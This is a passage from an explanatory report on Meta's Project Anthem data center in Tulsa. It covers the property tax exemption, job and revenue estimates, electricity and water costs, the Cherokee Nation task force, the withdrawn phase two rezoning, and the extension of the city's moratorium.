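Estimates of economic activity vary even more. The council's 2024 recap listed up to $50 million in direct and indirect activity but gave no time period. The Tulsa Flyer reported that PartnerTulsa's project plan puts the activity from three years of construction at $3.3 billion. The $50 million may refer to the data center's operation rather than its construction, which would explain much of the gap.

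The larger figure still looks too high as a measure of what Tulsa gains. It is based on $800 million of construction, so every dollar the company spends would have to generate more than three dollars of other activity. Such estimates usually add up the sales as money passes from the company to a contractor, a supplier and a shop, so they count some of the same money more than once. They are not estimates of income or tax revenue. Much of a data center's budget also goes to computers made elsewhere, as a researcher pointed out in KERA News' *Are data centers actually going to help the economy?* (2026).

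The construction jobs are temporary. The city in 2024 and the state in 2026 both expected about 1,000 workers, which the state described as the peak over three years of construction. Specialized contractors from outside the area often fill many such jobs, according to Oklahoma State University Extension. Meta says it gives priority to local labor and materials. It could support the claim about labor by publishing how many of the workers live in the Tulsa area.

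### Infrastructure, fees and grants

The $25 million of roads, sewers and water lines is a more certain benefit, because the developer has already built it. Its value to anyone else depends on later development in the Fair Oaks park. Some of the work may serve only the data center, but Meta is the park's first anchor tenant, and better roads and pipes could attract others. Michelle Barnett of PartnerTulsa said in the state's announcement that more than 20 years ago, city leaders had envisioned the park as a hub for jobs.

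A factory on the 340 acres might have employed many more people than the data center. But no other anchor tenant had come in two decades, so without the project the land might have stayed farmland for some years.

Franchise fees, which Lakin had listed among the benefits, could matter more to the city than the property tax does. They are usually a percentage of a utility's sales in the city, and the property tax exemption does not reduce them. For example, a data center using a steady 100 megawatts would consume 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, its annual bill would be about $53 million, and each percentage point of the fee would bring in about $530,000. A 3 percent fee would go entirely to the city and would exceed the $1.44 million in property tax that all six bodies share.

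Sales tax is a less promising source of revenue. The state exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on computers and other equipment, according to the Oklahoma Department of Commerce's *Oklahoma Data Center Industry Tax Incentives*, and some can also buy electricity tax-free. City sales taxes in Oklahoma generally follow the state's exemptions. It is unclear whether Meta will qualify, but if it does, Tulsa will lose sales tax on the equipment, which may be the most expensive part of the project.

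Construction can still produce sales tax from building materials and workers' spending on hotels and meals. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, extra sales tax from a Meta data center helped pay for teacher bonuses of up to $50,000, according to Oklahoma State University Extension. Tulsa is much larger, so a similar amount of spending would make less difference to its budget.

Meta has also promised $3 million in grants to community initiatives in the area, including Eastside Rise, the Tulsa Flyer reported. Schools and nonprofits in Tulsa, Rogers and Wagoner counties can apply for a separate grant program, which the company planned to start in the fall. Meta will also contribute to funds that help residents who are struggling with their water and power bills. Barnett defended the economic agreement partly by pointing to future grants, KJRH reported. The $3 million equals about 1.5 percent of the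 $204 million exemption. Oklahoma State University Extension advises communities to treat voluntary gifts as a supplement, since they usually fall outside the contract.

The training program may last longer. Tulsa Tech and Tulsa Community College plan to graduate more than 200 students a year in fields such as fiber optics, structured cabling and data analytics. Each year's class would be at least twice the size of the data center's permanent staff, so most graduates will need jobs elsewhere. The skills are useful in other industries, but the program's value to Tulsa depends on whether local employers want them.

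### Dutton's claim and the research

Jackie Dutton argued that the economic data did not show data centers raising revenue for the city as a whole. Taken literally, this is too strong for Project Anthem, which should bring in more tax and fees than the farmland did. Her argument is stronger when applied to the whole city, because Catoosa's schools will probably benefit most from the property tax, and the children in Dutton's own district mostly attend other schools. There is also no public account of what the city will spend to serve the site, so a net gain can't be calculated.

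Economists disagree about whether data centers create many jobs outside the facilities themselves. Hicks (2025), an economist at Ball State University, compared employment in Texas counties with and without new data centers and found almost no local effects, with one possible exception. A later working paper by Hicks and colleagues found a small, temporary rise in construction employment and no effect on computer systems design, according to Oklahoma State University Extension. Texas is a useful comparison because it also gives data centers property and sales tax breaks.

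Other researchers have found more job growth. The researcher KERA News interviewed reported about 1 percent more jobs in the first three years after data centers arrived, and gains outside construction grew over time. In a county with 100,000 jobs, that would be 1,000 jobs, far more than the data center itself would employ. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) compares places that gained data centers with weighted combinations of similar places that did not. The May version, which covers about 770 facilities, puts the increase in private employment at 4 to 5 percent. Bahar and Wright have since revised their employment findings with a larger sample, according to an editor's note in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* (2026), so the May figure should carry little weight.

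Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, also found lasting gains in jobs and businesses, along with higher house prices, which benefit homeowners but not renters. The job result is fragile, because the estimate for total employment fell by a third and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for differences between states.

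These studies make a small gain in jobs plausible for Tulsa, but they do not justify an 85 percent exemption, because a data center would bring the same workers and contractors even if it paid its full tax. Hicks is skeptical about the jobs, but he says in Straight Arrow News' *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact* that a data center could leave residents significantly better off if it paid its full property taxes, covered its power and water infrastructure, and protected nearby homes from noise and emissions. Project Anthem will not pay its full property taxes for 25 years. In his own column, Hicks advises local governments to be reluctant to give special tax deals.

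Tulsa's exemption is not unusual. Cobler and Keemahill (2026), in *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, found that 53 local tax agreements for 34 data centers guaranteed a total of 465 jobs. That is more than $2 million in forgone tax per guaranteed job, close to Tulsa's figure if Project Anthem employs 100 people. About half of the Texas agreements required no jobs. Jacobson (2026), in *Georgia's building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools*, reported a watchdog group's estimate that such tax breaks could cost Georgia schools hundreds of millions of dollars. Such estimates also depend on how many of the projects would have come without the tax breaks.

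The new zoning rules will not determine how much tax the next data center pays. A developer that meets every limit on noise and distance could still ask for its own incentive district, which would need a separate council vote. Before that vote, councilors could ask for the value of the servers, each taxing body's share and a binding commitment on the number of jobs. They could also start by offering a smaller exemption.

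## Electricity and water

Only six public bodies share the property tax from Project Anthem, but every customer of Public Service Company of Oklahoma (PSO), the electric utility serving Tulsa, helps pay for the same power system. A family that gains nothing from the tax could still see a higher bill because of the data center. Water raises a similar problem, since Tulsa's households and businesses share the same reservoirs, treatment plants and mains. The Oklahoma Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, sets the price of electricity, so the city can't control it through zoning, although zoning can keep a data center away from houses.

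### How a large customer changes other people's bills

A regulated utility adds up the cost of its plants, lines and fuel, plus a return for its investors. The commission decides how much of the total each group of customers pays. A new customer adds to the costs but also helps pay for the whole system by buying electricity.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year and sells 20 million megawatt-hours at an average price of $50 each. A data center then buys 2 million more, a steady demand of about 230 megawatts. If serving it costs $130 million a year and everyone pays the same average price, that price rises to $51.36. Existing customers pay 2.7 percent more, or about $27 million a year. If serving the data center costs only $80 million, the price falls to $49.09 and existing customers save money.

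Utilities argue that data centers could save ratepayers money. Matt Rahn, a PSO spokesman, said that new large customers had historically helped spread fixed costs, according to The Frontier's *Oklahoma’s data center boom is about to hit the grid*. Bohnen (2026), in *Utilities contend data centers could lead to savings for ratepayers*, covered the same argument in September. But this pattern may not continue, because PSO expects to run short of power. A utility with idle plants can serve a new customer cheaply, whereas a new plant usually costs more than an old one that customers have largely paid off.

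The worst case is a data center that closes early. In the example, the other customers would then have to cover up to $1.13 billion, minus the utility's fuel savings, and could pay as much as 13 percent more than before the data center came. In June 2025, commission staff warned that utilities might build for speculative projects that never opened, The Frontier reported.

### What PSO is building and charging

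Oklahoma passed a law in 2025 that lets energy-hungry facilities build their own power supply. Bennett-Steele (2026) found in *Some data centers are building their own power plants* that most of the data centers announced in the state still plan to work with local utilities. In late 2025, PSO had contracts or letters of agreement with 11 new large customers, with a combined demand of about 779 megawatts. The Frontier reported that one customer, which it did not name, had recently signed a preliminary letter for a demand that would eventually exceed 1,000 megawatts.

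PSO forecast that by 2031 it would be 3,124 megawatts, or 31 percent, short of power unless it acquired new sources. The 779 megawatts would account for about a quarter of that gap. The forecast leaves out plants PSO has yet to buy or build, so it is not a prediction of blackouts. Households are more likely to see higher bills than a shortage.

PSO won approval in 2025 to buy the Green Country power plant in Jenks, just south of Tulsa, for $730 million because it expected demand to grow, according to OK Energy Today's *Data Centers to demand more power from PSO’s parent company* (2025). In September 2025, it applied to recover more than $1.25 billion in costs for further purchases and construction, including $539.8 million to build gas generators.

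Another 2025 law, Senate Bill 998, allows a utility to start charging customers for a new gas plant when construction begins. Ken Miller, a vice president of Oklahoma Gas and Electric (OG&E), the state's other large utility, compared this to paying off the interest on a mortgage early. A.J. Singer, a lawyer for the Oklahoma chapter of AARP, compared it to charging tenants more so that their landlord can build apartments for other people. Early payment does cut the total financing cost, but a customer who moves away before the plant opens pays for a plant they never use.

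PSO filed a general rate request in January 2026 that would have raised a typical bill by about $25 a month, or 15 percent (Cherokee Nation, 2026, *Report on the Impact of Data Centers*). The whole request was for $600 million (Lyon, 2026, *Oklahoma Corporation Commission continues review of PSO’s proposed $600 million rate increase*). In the fall, the Oklahoma Corporation Commission approved higher residential rates and ordered refunds only for non-residential customers (Hobbs, 2026, *Oklahoma commissioners approve higher PSO rates for residents*).

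Project Anthem was still under construction, but PSO could already have spent money preparing for it and for other large customers. The Cherokee Nation's task force on data centers thought such customers explained some of the request, along with inflation and the replacement of old equipment, but it found no source that isolated their share. *Here's why Oklahoma electric bills are going up* (Eger, 2026) reports that state lawmakers and regulators also described data centers as only one reason for rising bills.

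The independent monitor of the mid-Atlantic power market attributed nearly 70 percent of a recent rise in wholesale costs, about $9.3 billion, to data centers. The task force cautioned that this figure might not apply to Oklahoma, which is on a different regional grid.

### Special rates and House Bill 2992

A large-load tariff is a special rate for very large users, meant to keep the cost of serving them off other people's bills. PSO's parent company, American Electric Power, proposed one in Ohio in 2024. According to OK Energy Today's *PSO parent’s proposal focuses on financial risk of power-hungry data centers* (2024), it would apply to new data centers that use 25 megawatts or more. Their owners would have to commit to buying power for years and pay substantial penalties if they canceled. In the example above, such a tariff would charge the data center the full $130 million and require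 it to keep paying for some years if it left.

House Bill 2992 applies the same principle in Oklahoma. In March 2026, while the bill was awaiting a House vote, Maranon described it as making power companies cover the cost of new infrastructure for data centers. According to the Cherokee Nation report's summary, the law that passed makes the data centers pay instead. Both chambers approved it unanimously, Governor Kevin Stitt signed it on May 11, and it took effect on July 1.

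The law covers new customers that add at least 75 megawatts of demand, the same threshold Oklahoma City uses for its exemption. These customers must pay under separate tariffs and sign long-term agreements that cover the infrastructure for their own projects. Developers must also notify nearby landowners and local officials within 60 days of buying land or face a penalty of $1,500 a day. This notice requirement could give neighbors of projects like Project Anthem an earlier warning.

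The law's effect now depends largely on how the commission applies it. The commission can easily charge a data center's owner for a substation next door, but it will have a much harder time dividing the far higher cost of a gas plant that also serves a refinery and half a million homes. The law also would not cover a data center just under 75 megawatts, about three times the size of the smallest ones covered by the Ohio proposal.

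OG&E filed a large-load tariff in June after the commission ordered it to draw one up (Bennett-Steele, 2026, *OG&E proposes new data center agreement*). PSO told The Frontier in late 2025 that it was evaluating a tariff, but the available evidence does not show whether it has filed one. In July 2026, PSO announced support for the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge (Cooper, 2026, *PSO supports Ratepayer Protection Pledge*). A pledge is a weaker protection than a tariff because the commission can enforce a tariff.

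### Meta's promise to pay for its electricity

The state's announcement of the project does not give its expected power demand, but this can be roughly estimated from the project's size or cost. The two hyperscale data centers proposed in Charlotte would use between 171 and 400 watts per square foot, and at those rates Meta's 2 million square feet would need about 340 to 800 megawatts. But a data center often costs $10 million or more per megawatt before the servers are installed, which would make a $1 billion project closer to 100 megawatts. If Project Anthem was one of the 11 customers PSO had signed by late 2025, its contracted demand was below 779 megawatts.

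These estimates are too far apart to show how much new generation PSO needs for the site. Both exceed the 75-megawatt threshold in House Bill 2992, the lower one only slightly. The law still may not apply, because it covers new customers and Meta arranged its supply with PSO years in advance. The commission would have to decide whether an agreement made before July 2026 counts as new.

According to the Oklahoma Department of Commerce, Meta will cover the full cost of the energy it uses and, through its utility bills, pay hundreds of millions of dollars toward substations, transmission lines and other grid infrastructure. In a story the Tulsa Flyer published, Meta vice president Gary Demasi told The Oklahoma Eagle that the company pays "100%" for the improvements it needs and that it was important that no one else pay a higher rate because of it.

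The promise is valuable if Meta keeps it, but the state's wording is looser than Demasi's. The state says Meta will "help pay" for the grid, which may cover only part of what the grid needs because of Meta. The examples are substations and transmission lines, but PSO's largest cost is for generation. The announcement also omits how long Meta must keep buying power, its minimum annual payment and what it would owe if it left early. Those terms would determine whether other customers are protected from the worst case.

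The task force cited Meta's commitment as evidence that developers near the Cherokee Nation Reservation were already covering their own costs. Its source was the state's announcement, so the citation repeats the promise without verifying it. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy has likewise said that Meta pays its full cost of service under their deal, but consumer groups dispute that, S&P Global reported. Their disagreement shows how much can depend on which costs are attributed to Meta.

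### Matching electricity with clean energy

Meta has also committed to match its electricity use with 100 percent clean energy. A company does this by paying for as much wind, solar or other clean power over a year as it uses. That power doesn't have to be delivered directly to the company or generated in the same hours that the company uses electricity.

Suppose a data center uses 100 megawatts around the clock, and its owner pays for a solar farm that averages 200 megawatts for 12 hours a day and produces nothing for the other 12. Over a full day, the farm produces as much electricity as the data center uses. But at night the data center runs on whatever plants the grid has available, and in Oklahoma those often burn natural gas, which supplied about 65 percent of the state's power in 2024, according to figures in the task force's report.

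Matching still has some value because a new solar farm that would not exist without Meta's money displaces gas during the day. The state announced that Meta has contracts for projects adding more than 1,500 megawatts of clean energy to Oklahoma's grid. Wind and solar farms produce only part of their maximum over a year. At 25 to 40 percent, these projects would average 375 to 600 megawatts, enough to match all but the higher estimates of Project Anthem's use, if Meta does not count the same power toward its data centers in other states.

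Matching a data center's yearly electricity use with clean energy does little to ensure that PSO has enough capacity on a still, hot evening when air conditioners are running. PSO might have to build a gas generator for a data center even if its owner truthfully reports 100 percent clean energy.

### How cooling uses water

Many large data centers cool their servers with water, which carries heat away from the equipment and releases it into the air as some of the water evaporates. In an open system, about 80 percent of the water evaporates and most of the rest goes to a sewage treatment plant, according to the Cherokee Nation report. The evaporated water is lost to the local supply.

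Closed cooling systems reuse water and have cut consumption by 50 to 70 percent, though they cost more to install and still need topping up. Air cooling and some newer methods use less water but more electricity, which shifts part of the water use to power plants, many of which need water for cooling. The task force cited a national average of about 1.2 gallons of water for each kilowatt-hour that data centers use.

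The state's announcement mentions "efficient water use" at the Tulsa site but does not specify the type of cooling or the number of gallons. The best available comparison is an International Energy Agency estimate, cited by the task force, that a 100-megawatt data center consumes about 530,000 gallons a day. That is about as much as 6,200 Oklahomans use at home, and would equal about 1.5 percent of household use in Tulsa, which has somewhat more than 400,000 residents. At the same rate, an 800-megawatt data center would consume more than 4 million gallons a day.

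The lower figure probably wouldn't cause shortages on an average day, but the higher one would be a serious new demand, especially in a hot summer, when lawns and cooling systems both need the most water. Whether Tulsa could meet it depends on how much spare capacity its reservoirs and treatment plants have on the busiest days, so the city should publish that capacity alongside Meta's expected peak use. The state's 2025 water plan projects that demand for surface water will exceed supply by 2075 in more than half of its planning regions, and the task force noted that some of the largest gaps were in the Central and Middle Arkansas regions.

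State law does little to help Tulsa limit or track data centers' water use. Senate Bill 259, which Stitt signed on May 29, 2026, requires data centers that cool with groundwater to use closed systems or others that consume little water, but Project Anthem will use city water, which comes from lakes. Vassallo (2026) reports in *A loophole leaves Oklahoma data center water consumption largely untracked* that data centers buying water from a utility also avoid state water permits, so the state does not track most of their use. The city will have its own meter readings and could publish them.

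### Who pays for the pipes

City water systems supply 97 percent of the water that data centers use, and residents can end up paying for upgrades to those systems, according to the Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026). The foundation wants developers to pay the full cost of the upgrades, including any new capacity.

Meta has promised to pay the full cost of water and wastewater service for its site. KJRH reported that the company worked out the arrangement with the Tulsa Metropolitan Utility Authority, the public trust responsible for the city's water and sewer systems. The developer had already paid for water mains and sewers as part of its $25 million in infrastructure.

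That covers the pipes to the site, but it is less clear who would pay if the city later had to enlarge a treatment plant partly because of Project Anthem. A bill based on today's average cost of water would not cover Meta's share of a more expensive new plant, just as an average electricity price can leave other customers paying for a new power station.

### Saving water on farms

Meta aims to be "water positive" in 2030, which means restoring more water than it consumes. In Oklahoma it will work with Phytech, a company whose sensors measure how much water crops need so that farmers can irrigate less. The ten-year project covers about 1,500 acres of corn, soybeans, winter wheat and other crops, and Meta expects it to save more than 50 million gallons a year.

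The saving is plausible. It comes to about 33,000 gallons an acre, or a little over an inch of water across each field, and a farmer could well save that much over a season by watering at better times.

It is harder to tell whether 50 million gallons is enough. KJRH reported Meta's claim that the project would restore 100 percent of the water consumed. For that to be true, the data center must use no more than about 137,000 gallons a day, a quarter of the estimate for a typical 100-megawatt facility. The table compares the farm savings with what data centers of different sizes might consume, using that estimate for open cooling and the 50 to 70 percent reduction for closed systems.

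| Size of data center | Water consumed per year, open cooling | Water consumed per year, closed cooling | Share the farm project would replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | 193 million gallons | 58 to 97 million gallons | 26 percent if open, 52 to 86 percent if closed |
| 340 megawatts | 658 million gallons | 197 to 329 million gallons | 8 percent if open, 15 to 25 percent if closed |
| 800 megawatts | 1.55 billion gallons | 464 to 774 million gallons | 3 percent if open, 6 to 11 percent if closed |

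The restoration project falls short in every case. Meta's claim could still be right if its design uses much less water than in these cases, or if it is counting other restoration projects. Meta could show whether the claim is right by publishing its expected water use.

Cheyenna Morgan, the east Tulsa organizer, told The Oklahoma Eagle that the industry's claim of a net positive effect on water was "a lie." The story did not include her reasons, but location is a good reason to doubt the claim. Saving water on a farm helps the place losing water only if both use the same source. Tulsa gets its drinking water mainly from Oologah, Spavinaw and Eucha lakes, northeast of the city. If the farms draw on the rivers that feed those lakes, the savings could leave more water for Tulsa. If they pump from an aquifer in western Oklahoma, where much of the state's irrigated land lies, the savings could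 help that area without adding to Tulsa's supply.

The state's announcement doesn't give the farms' location, so the objection remains unresolved. The evidence doesn't show that the claim is a lie, because Meta may restore as much water as it promises, but outside Tulsa. Also, water that a farmer saves in May does not necessarily relieve the city's system in August.

Using a gallon less on a farm also doesn't always add a gallon to the total water supply. Some of the excess water that farmers apply soaks back into the ground or runs into a stream, where someone else can use it, so pumping less of it mainly saves energy. Most of the water in an open cooling system, by contrast, evaporates. The fairest comparison would be between the water the data center evaporates and the water the crops no longer lose to the air.

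### The Cherokee Nation's task force

Chuck Hoskin Jr., the principal chief of the Cherokee Nation, set up a task force on data centers in February 2026. Christina Justice, the tribe's secretary of natural resources, led its nine members. The others included the chief of staff, the chief information officer, a deputy attorney general, a cultural advisor and officials responsible for economic development and environmental protection. They met over three months to answer 11 questions about hyperscale data centers, including their locations, their environmental effects and the tribe's use of AI. Their report is dated June 30, and the tribe announced it on August 5, according to Bartlesville Radio's *Cherokee Nation Reviews Data Center Policy Following Task Force Report*.

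Project Anthem is near the Cherokee Nation Reservation but outside it, so the tribe has no direct authority over the site. Cherokee households could still pay for the project through their electric bills, because PSO serves part of the reservation. The task force called electricity rates and cost shifting the main economic harm to citizens, and noted that a town without a data center could pay higher bills and receive none of the tax revenue.

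The task force also surveyed Cherokee citizens through the tribe's online portal and received 1,593 responses. Sixty-four percent opposed hyperscale data centers on the reservation, 14 percent supported them and the rest were unsure. The respondents chose to take part, but the survey reached far more people than any public meeting in Tulsa. Nearly three-quarters of respondents had used generative AI tools, but someone can use a service and still object to where a company builds or who pays for it.

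The task force found that environmental effects varied so much with cooling, location and power source that officials should judge each project separately. Councilor Anthony Archie also favors this approach. The task force estimated that a half-used 100-megawatt data center would emit 382 million pounds of carbon dioxide a year on grid power, and 228 million if it burned gas on site for its own power. The second figure is wrong because the task force halved the electricity use twice. The correct figure is 456 million pounds, about a fifth more than on grid power. The task force also wrote incorrectly that Tulsa had already approved both phases of Project Anthem, although phase two never got its rezoning.

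The task force recommended that the tribe monitor new projects, press companies to consult it early, and form an advisory committee to evaluate proposals. Hoskin went further and banned hyperscale data centers on tribally owned and trust land, according to Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation issues data center task force report*. The tribe also will not consider supporting one elsewhere on the reservation without thorough consultation. The ban may change little, because the task force already thought the tribe was unlikely to use its scarce trust land for data centers, and most of the projects it knew of were on private or city land.

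The report does not answer Bellis's question about how many data centers the region could support. That would require figures for the utilities' spare capacity and each project's demand. The report does point to a way to get some of them, through a binding agreement requiring a developer to report its electricity and water use on a public dashboard. Tulsa would have had the most leverage to ask for one in 2024, before it granted Project Anthem's tax exemption, but it could still require one from the next company that asks for an incentive.

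## What happened to Project Anthem and the pause after the vote

Five days after the council adopted the moratorium, Project Anthem's developer dropped its request to rezone about 375 acres for phase two. The city announced the withdrawal on Monday, March 30, two days before the planning commission was due to hear the case. Construction of phase one continued. By early December, councilors were preparing to extend the moratorium, which had not stopped any project that reporters knew of.

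### The request to rezone the phase two land

The developer needed two approvals for phase two, because Tulsa has a land use plan as well as a zoning map. The zoning map determines what an owner can do with a property now, and the plan shows what the city wants the area to become. The phase two land, between 11th and 21st streets near the Creek Turnpike, was zoned for agriculture. The plan designated it "Neighborhood," for future houses, small businesses and parks. The developer wanted to change that designation to "Employment" and the zoning to industrial.

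City planners recommended denying both changes, which Orr called a rare step. Nathan Foster, the city's principal planner, said the industrial request was inconsistent with the neighborhood designation. The planners argued that the change would effectively cut off residential growth in the rest of the district. They also cited "insufficient justifications for the proposal," according to the Tulsa Flyer.

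These objections would apply just as well to a warehouse or a furniture factory, because none of them depends on how loud a data center is or how much water it uses. Better zoning rules for data centers would therefore not resolve them.

The loss of housing could be substantial. If builders used half of the 375 acres for houses, at four to the acre, the land would hold 750 homes. The developer could have replied that those homes might take a long time to be built, since the nearby industrial park took more than 20 years to attract its first anchor tenant. The city had set the land aside for a neighborhood, but phase one makes it less appealing for houses because some of them would stand beside a data center.

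### The delay of March 18

Lou Reynolds, the attorney who had applied for the phase one rezoning in 2023, also represented the developer on phase two. He told the planning commission on March 18 that he had not had time to respond to the staff report. The Tulsa Flyer reported that he had asked for data and maps to show why the project was justified. The commission voted unanimously to postpone the hearing to April 1.

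The residents who had come to oppose the rezoning could speak only about the postponement. Cheyenna Morgan called the postponement request "a subversive bait-and-switch," according to Orr. Jordan Harmon told KJRH that the outcome was disappointing but unsurprising.

A developer facing a critical staff report has a fair claim to two more weeks, but the commission could still have taken public comments on the project that afternoon and added them to the record for April. The developer then withdrew, which ended the case, so the 13 people who had signed up to speak never got to tell the commission what they thought of phase two.

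### Why the developer withdrew

Local coverage of the withdrawal included no explanation from the developer. KJRH reported that a city spokesperson said only that the company was exploring options and that phase two remained a possibility. Public Radio Tulsa attributed the withdrawal to the moratorium, and Native News Online attributed it to the community's opposition.

The timing suggests that the moratorium was not the main cause of the developer's withdrawal. On March 18 the draft ordinance could still have paused phase two, but Reynolds asked for time to strengthen his case. The council exempted phase two a week later, and the developer withdrew after that. A company worried mainly about the pause would have had more reason to withdraw before the exemption than after it.

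The vote may still have discouraged the developer, who could expect strong political opposition to a second site after nineteen people had spoken for the pause and no councilor had voted against it. But the same councilors had exempted phase two, which suggests that at least some of them were willing to consider it.

Opposition from the city's planners is a more likely main cause. Reynolds could collect more data and maps, but the city's plan would still call for a neighborhood. The planning commission and the council could have disagreed with staff, but they would have had to explain to a room full of opponents why an industrial site was better than future homes. By withdrawing, the developer also avoided a formal denial, which opponents could have cited against any later request.

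Public anger and the staff recommendation together probably led the developer to stop at the end of March. People had been writing to the planners and filling meetings before March 18, and the developer had pressed on, so their opposition alone does not explain the decision. But it did make overruling the planners much less attractive.

A similar case nearby supports this view. Also on March 30, the developer Beale Infrastructure withdrew its rezoning application for Project Atlas, a proposed 270-acre data center in Coweta, about 30 miles southeast of Tulsa. The Tulsa Flyer (2026) reported that Beale had approached Coweta officials in 2024 and bought the land, but city commissioners voted 4-1 in January to deny the rezoning. Tulsa's moratorium did not apply in Coweta, and Beale withdrew after local officials had opposed its request, much as Tulsa's planners had opposed phase two. The two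 projects had different developers, though, and the shared date may be a coincidence.

Meta's own plans are the hardest cause to judge. Its public announcement was three weeks away, and a bitter hearing on April 1 would have been bad publicity. Meta may also have decided that it did not need the extra land yet. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, and the city said that phase two remained possible, which suggests that Meta had not lost interest in expanding.

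### Whether phase two has come back

There was no sign of a new application by early December. In August the Tulsa Flyer still described Project Anthem as a 340-acre data center, which is the size of phase one alone. Baxtel's *Project Anthem (Phase 2)*, an entry in an industry directory, lists the expansion as withdrawn and "cancelled before construction," which goes further than the city did. The entry also gives 2026 as the year built, although the expansion was never built, so its wording deserves little weight.

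The developer may have given up its exemption when it withdrew. If the exemption covered only the pending zoning case, as *Oklahoma Moratoria* describes it, it no longer applies. The developer could still file a new rezoning request during the pause, but it would have to wait for building permits like anyone else. If the exemption covers phase two as a project, it might still apply. The council could clarify what the exemption covers in the text of the extension.

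A new application would also face the old objection, because the plan would still designate the land for a neighborhood unless the council changed it. The developer could avoid that problem by finding land the plan already designates for employment. It could also ask for a smaller area and leave room for houses, although the longer setback that planners have proposed would then take up part of the site.

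### Construction of phase one

By late March, signs for the project stood at 21304 E. 11th St., the address the Tulsa Flyer gave for the campus. The roads, sewers and water lines were complete in April, and the data center was still under construction in August. No local report describes a halt to the work. The reports also don't specify how much of the building is finished, so it is unclear whether construction is on schedule.

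The planned completion date is 2028, but the state expected three years of construction, which would run to early 2029 if work began in early 2026. The three years may be rounded, or may include site preparation that began earlier. Companies also often open large data centers in stages. On a three-year schedule, the builders would have been less than a third of the way through by early December.

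Even a moratorium that lasted through 2027 would therefore probably end before most of the data center was running. Councilor Christian Bengel said early in the year that he wanted more clarity about what happens during construction and how it fits with city code. According to Mummolo, Morgan wanted the council to tell the neighborhoods what the project's actual impacts would be. The city could help with both concerns by publishing its inspection results and any complaints about the site during construction.

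### Whether the pause stopped anyone

There is no evidence that the moratorium blocked an application. Project Anthem, the only major project in the pipeline by Morgan's count, was exempt. The Tulsa Flyer's update five months later mentioned no company that had tried to apply and failed. There is also no sign that anyone had used the appeal process.

This is fairly good evidence about hyperscale data centers, which need so much land, power and water that reporters usually hear about them early. It is weaker evidence about small ones, because a company that wanted to put a modest server building on industrial land could have called the permit office, learned about the pause and gone elsewhere without anyone else noticing. City staff were not supposed to accept applications, so there might be no file. An appeal would be more likely to leave a record, but it might not make the news.

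In Oklahoma City, a business complained at once and the council soon exempted smaller data centers. No business is known to have asked Tulsa for such an exemption. Perhaps no small operator in Tulsa planned to build in 2026, or those that did were content to wait. The city could clarify this by publishing how many inquiries it turned away and how many appeals it received.

The pause may have had a larger effect on companies that never contacted the city, since a developer choosing among several states could have left Tulsa off its list. Supporters would consider that a success and Phil Lakin would consider it a loss, but neither side can use permit records to measure how often it happened.

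### The need for an extension

By August, the Planning Office's timetable made an extension likely, because its final recommendations were not due until November. If they had arrived on November 30 and the new rules had then taken as long as the 2024 amendment, the rules would have been ready around March 1, 2027, two months after the moratorium was due to expire.

Laura Bellis told the Tulsa Flyer in August that the work might be finished by the end of the year, but she made no promises.

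On November 19, Potter reported that Tulsa was poised to extend the pause. By December 2, Tomlinson was reporting that the moratorium was likely to continue through 2027 and that councilors expected to finish the new policies by March 31 of that year. At the pace of the 2024 amendment, they would finish about a month before that date.

The later date is probably a backstop, which would explain why the two dates are nine months apart. The current moratorium ends early if the council adopts new zoning rules. If the extension keeps that provision, the pause could end in the spring. Without it, the city would finish its rules but still refuse permits to companies willing to follow them.

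A late end date would remove some of the pressure to finish, and that pressure was part of Lakin's case for a short pause. An extension to June 30 would keep more of it while leaving three months for delays. With the longer extension, the council would be less likely to need another one, which would bring another round of headlines about Tulsa being closed to data centers.

If the pause lasted until December 31, 2027, it would have run for about 21 months, compared with the 12 Bellis first proposed.

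### What the council still had to decide

It is unclear from the available evidence whether the council had voted on the extension by December 5, or exactly how the extension was worded. Several of its terms could matter as much as the end date. The council could continue to allow rezonings during the pause or block them, as Oklahoma City does. It could let small data centers apply again. It could also drop the phase two exemption, which the developer no longer needs for the case it withdrew.

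The council had little time left to extend the moratorium. In March it had introduced the moratorium at one meeting and voted on it two weeks later. On the same schedule, it would have to introduce the extension by mid-December to vote before the end of the year, if it had not already done so.

Even a few weeks between the moratorium's expiry and the new rules could cause trouble. From January 1, companies could apply for permits on light industrial land under the 2024 rules, and any that got a permit and started building before the new rules passed might be able to finish under the 2024 rules. After nine months of publicity about the expiry date, developers would know when to apply.

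### The council after the August election

The 2026 city election guaranteed at least one new councilor, in Carol Bush's seat. Bellis, Lakin and Bengel will remain. The available evidence does not show who won the other races, including Jackie Dutton's in District 3.

The councilors elected in 2024 took office that December. If the new terms also start in December, the council that votes on the extension could differ slightly from the one that adopted the moratorium. This would probably make little difference to the result, because an ordinance ordinarily needs five of the nine votes and all nine councilors supported the pause in March. If only Bush's seat changed hands, at least four of the other eight councilors would have to turn against the pause to defeat an extension.

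The two councilors most favorable to data centers also have reasons to vote for extending the pause. Lakin accepted from the beginning that the planners might need longer, and more time would let Bengel argue for different rules. The council seems more likely to disagree over the length or the exemptions than over whether to extend the pause.

### Extensions in nearby cities

Other Oklahoma cities had extended their pauses a few weeks earlier. Oklahoma City's council voted unanimously on November 10 to extend its pause through December 2027 (Fieldcamp, 2026, *City Council extends pause on new data centers through end of 2027*). City leaders wanted more time to study the effects of data centers on electricity, water and nearby neighborhoods, according to KTOK. The suburb of Edmond extended its pause through June 2027 (Bennett-Steele, 2026, *Central Oklahoma cities extend pause on data center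 development*).

On June 15, Broken Arrow, Tulsa's neighbor to the southeast, began a six-month pause on accepting land use applications for data centers (City of Broken Arrow, 2026). In mid-August, a third of the way through the pause, the city was still hiring an expert to advise its study committee. Its council voted unanimously on November 16 to extend the pause by another six months, Potter reported, which would take it to about mid-June 2027.

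These decisions make extending Tulsa's pause less risky for business than it would have been in March, because a developer that Tulsa turns away can't simply move its project to Broken Arrow. They also make it riskier for Tulsa to let the pause lapse. If it did, Tulsa would be the only one of the four cities taking applications for large data centers on January 1, still under zoning rules that its planners want to replace.
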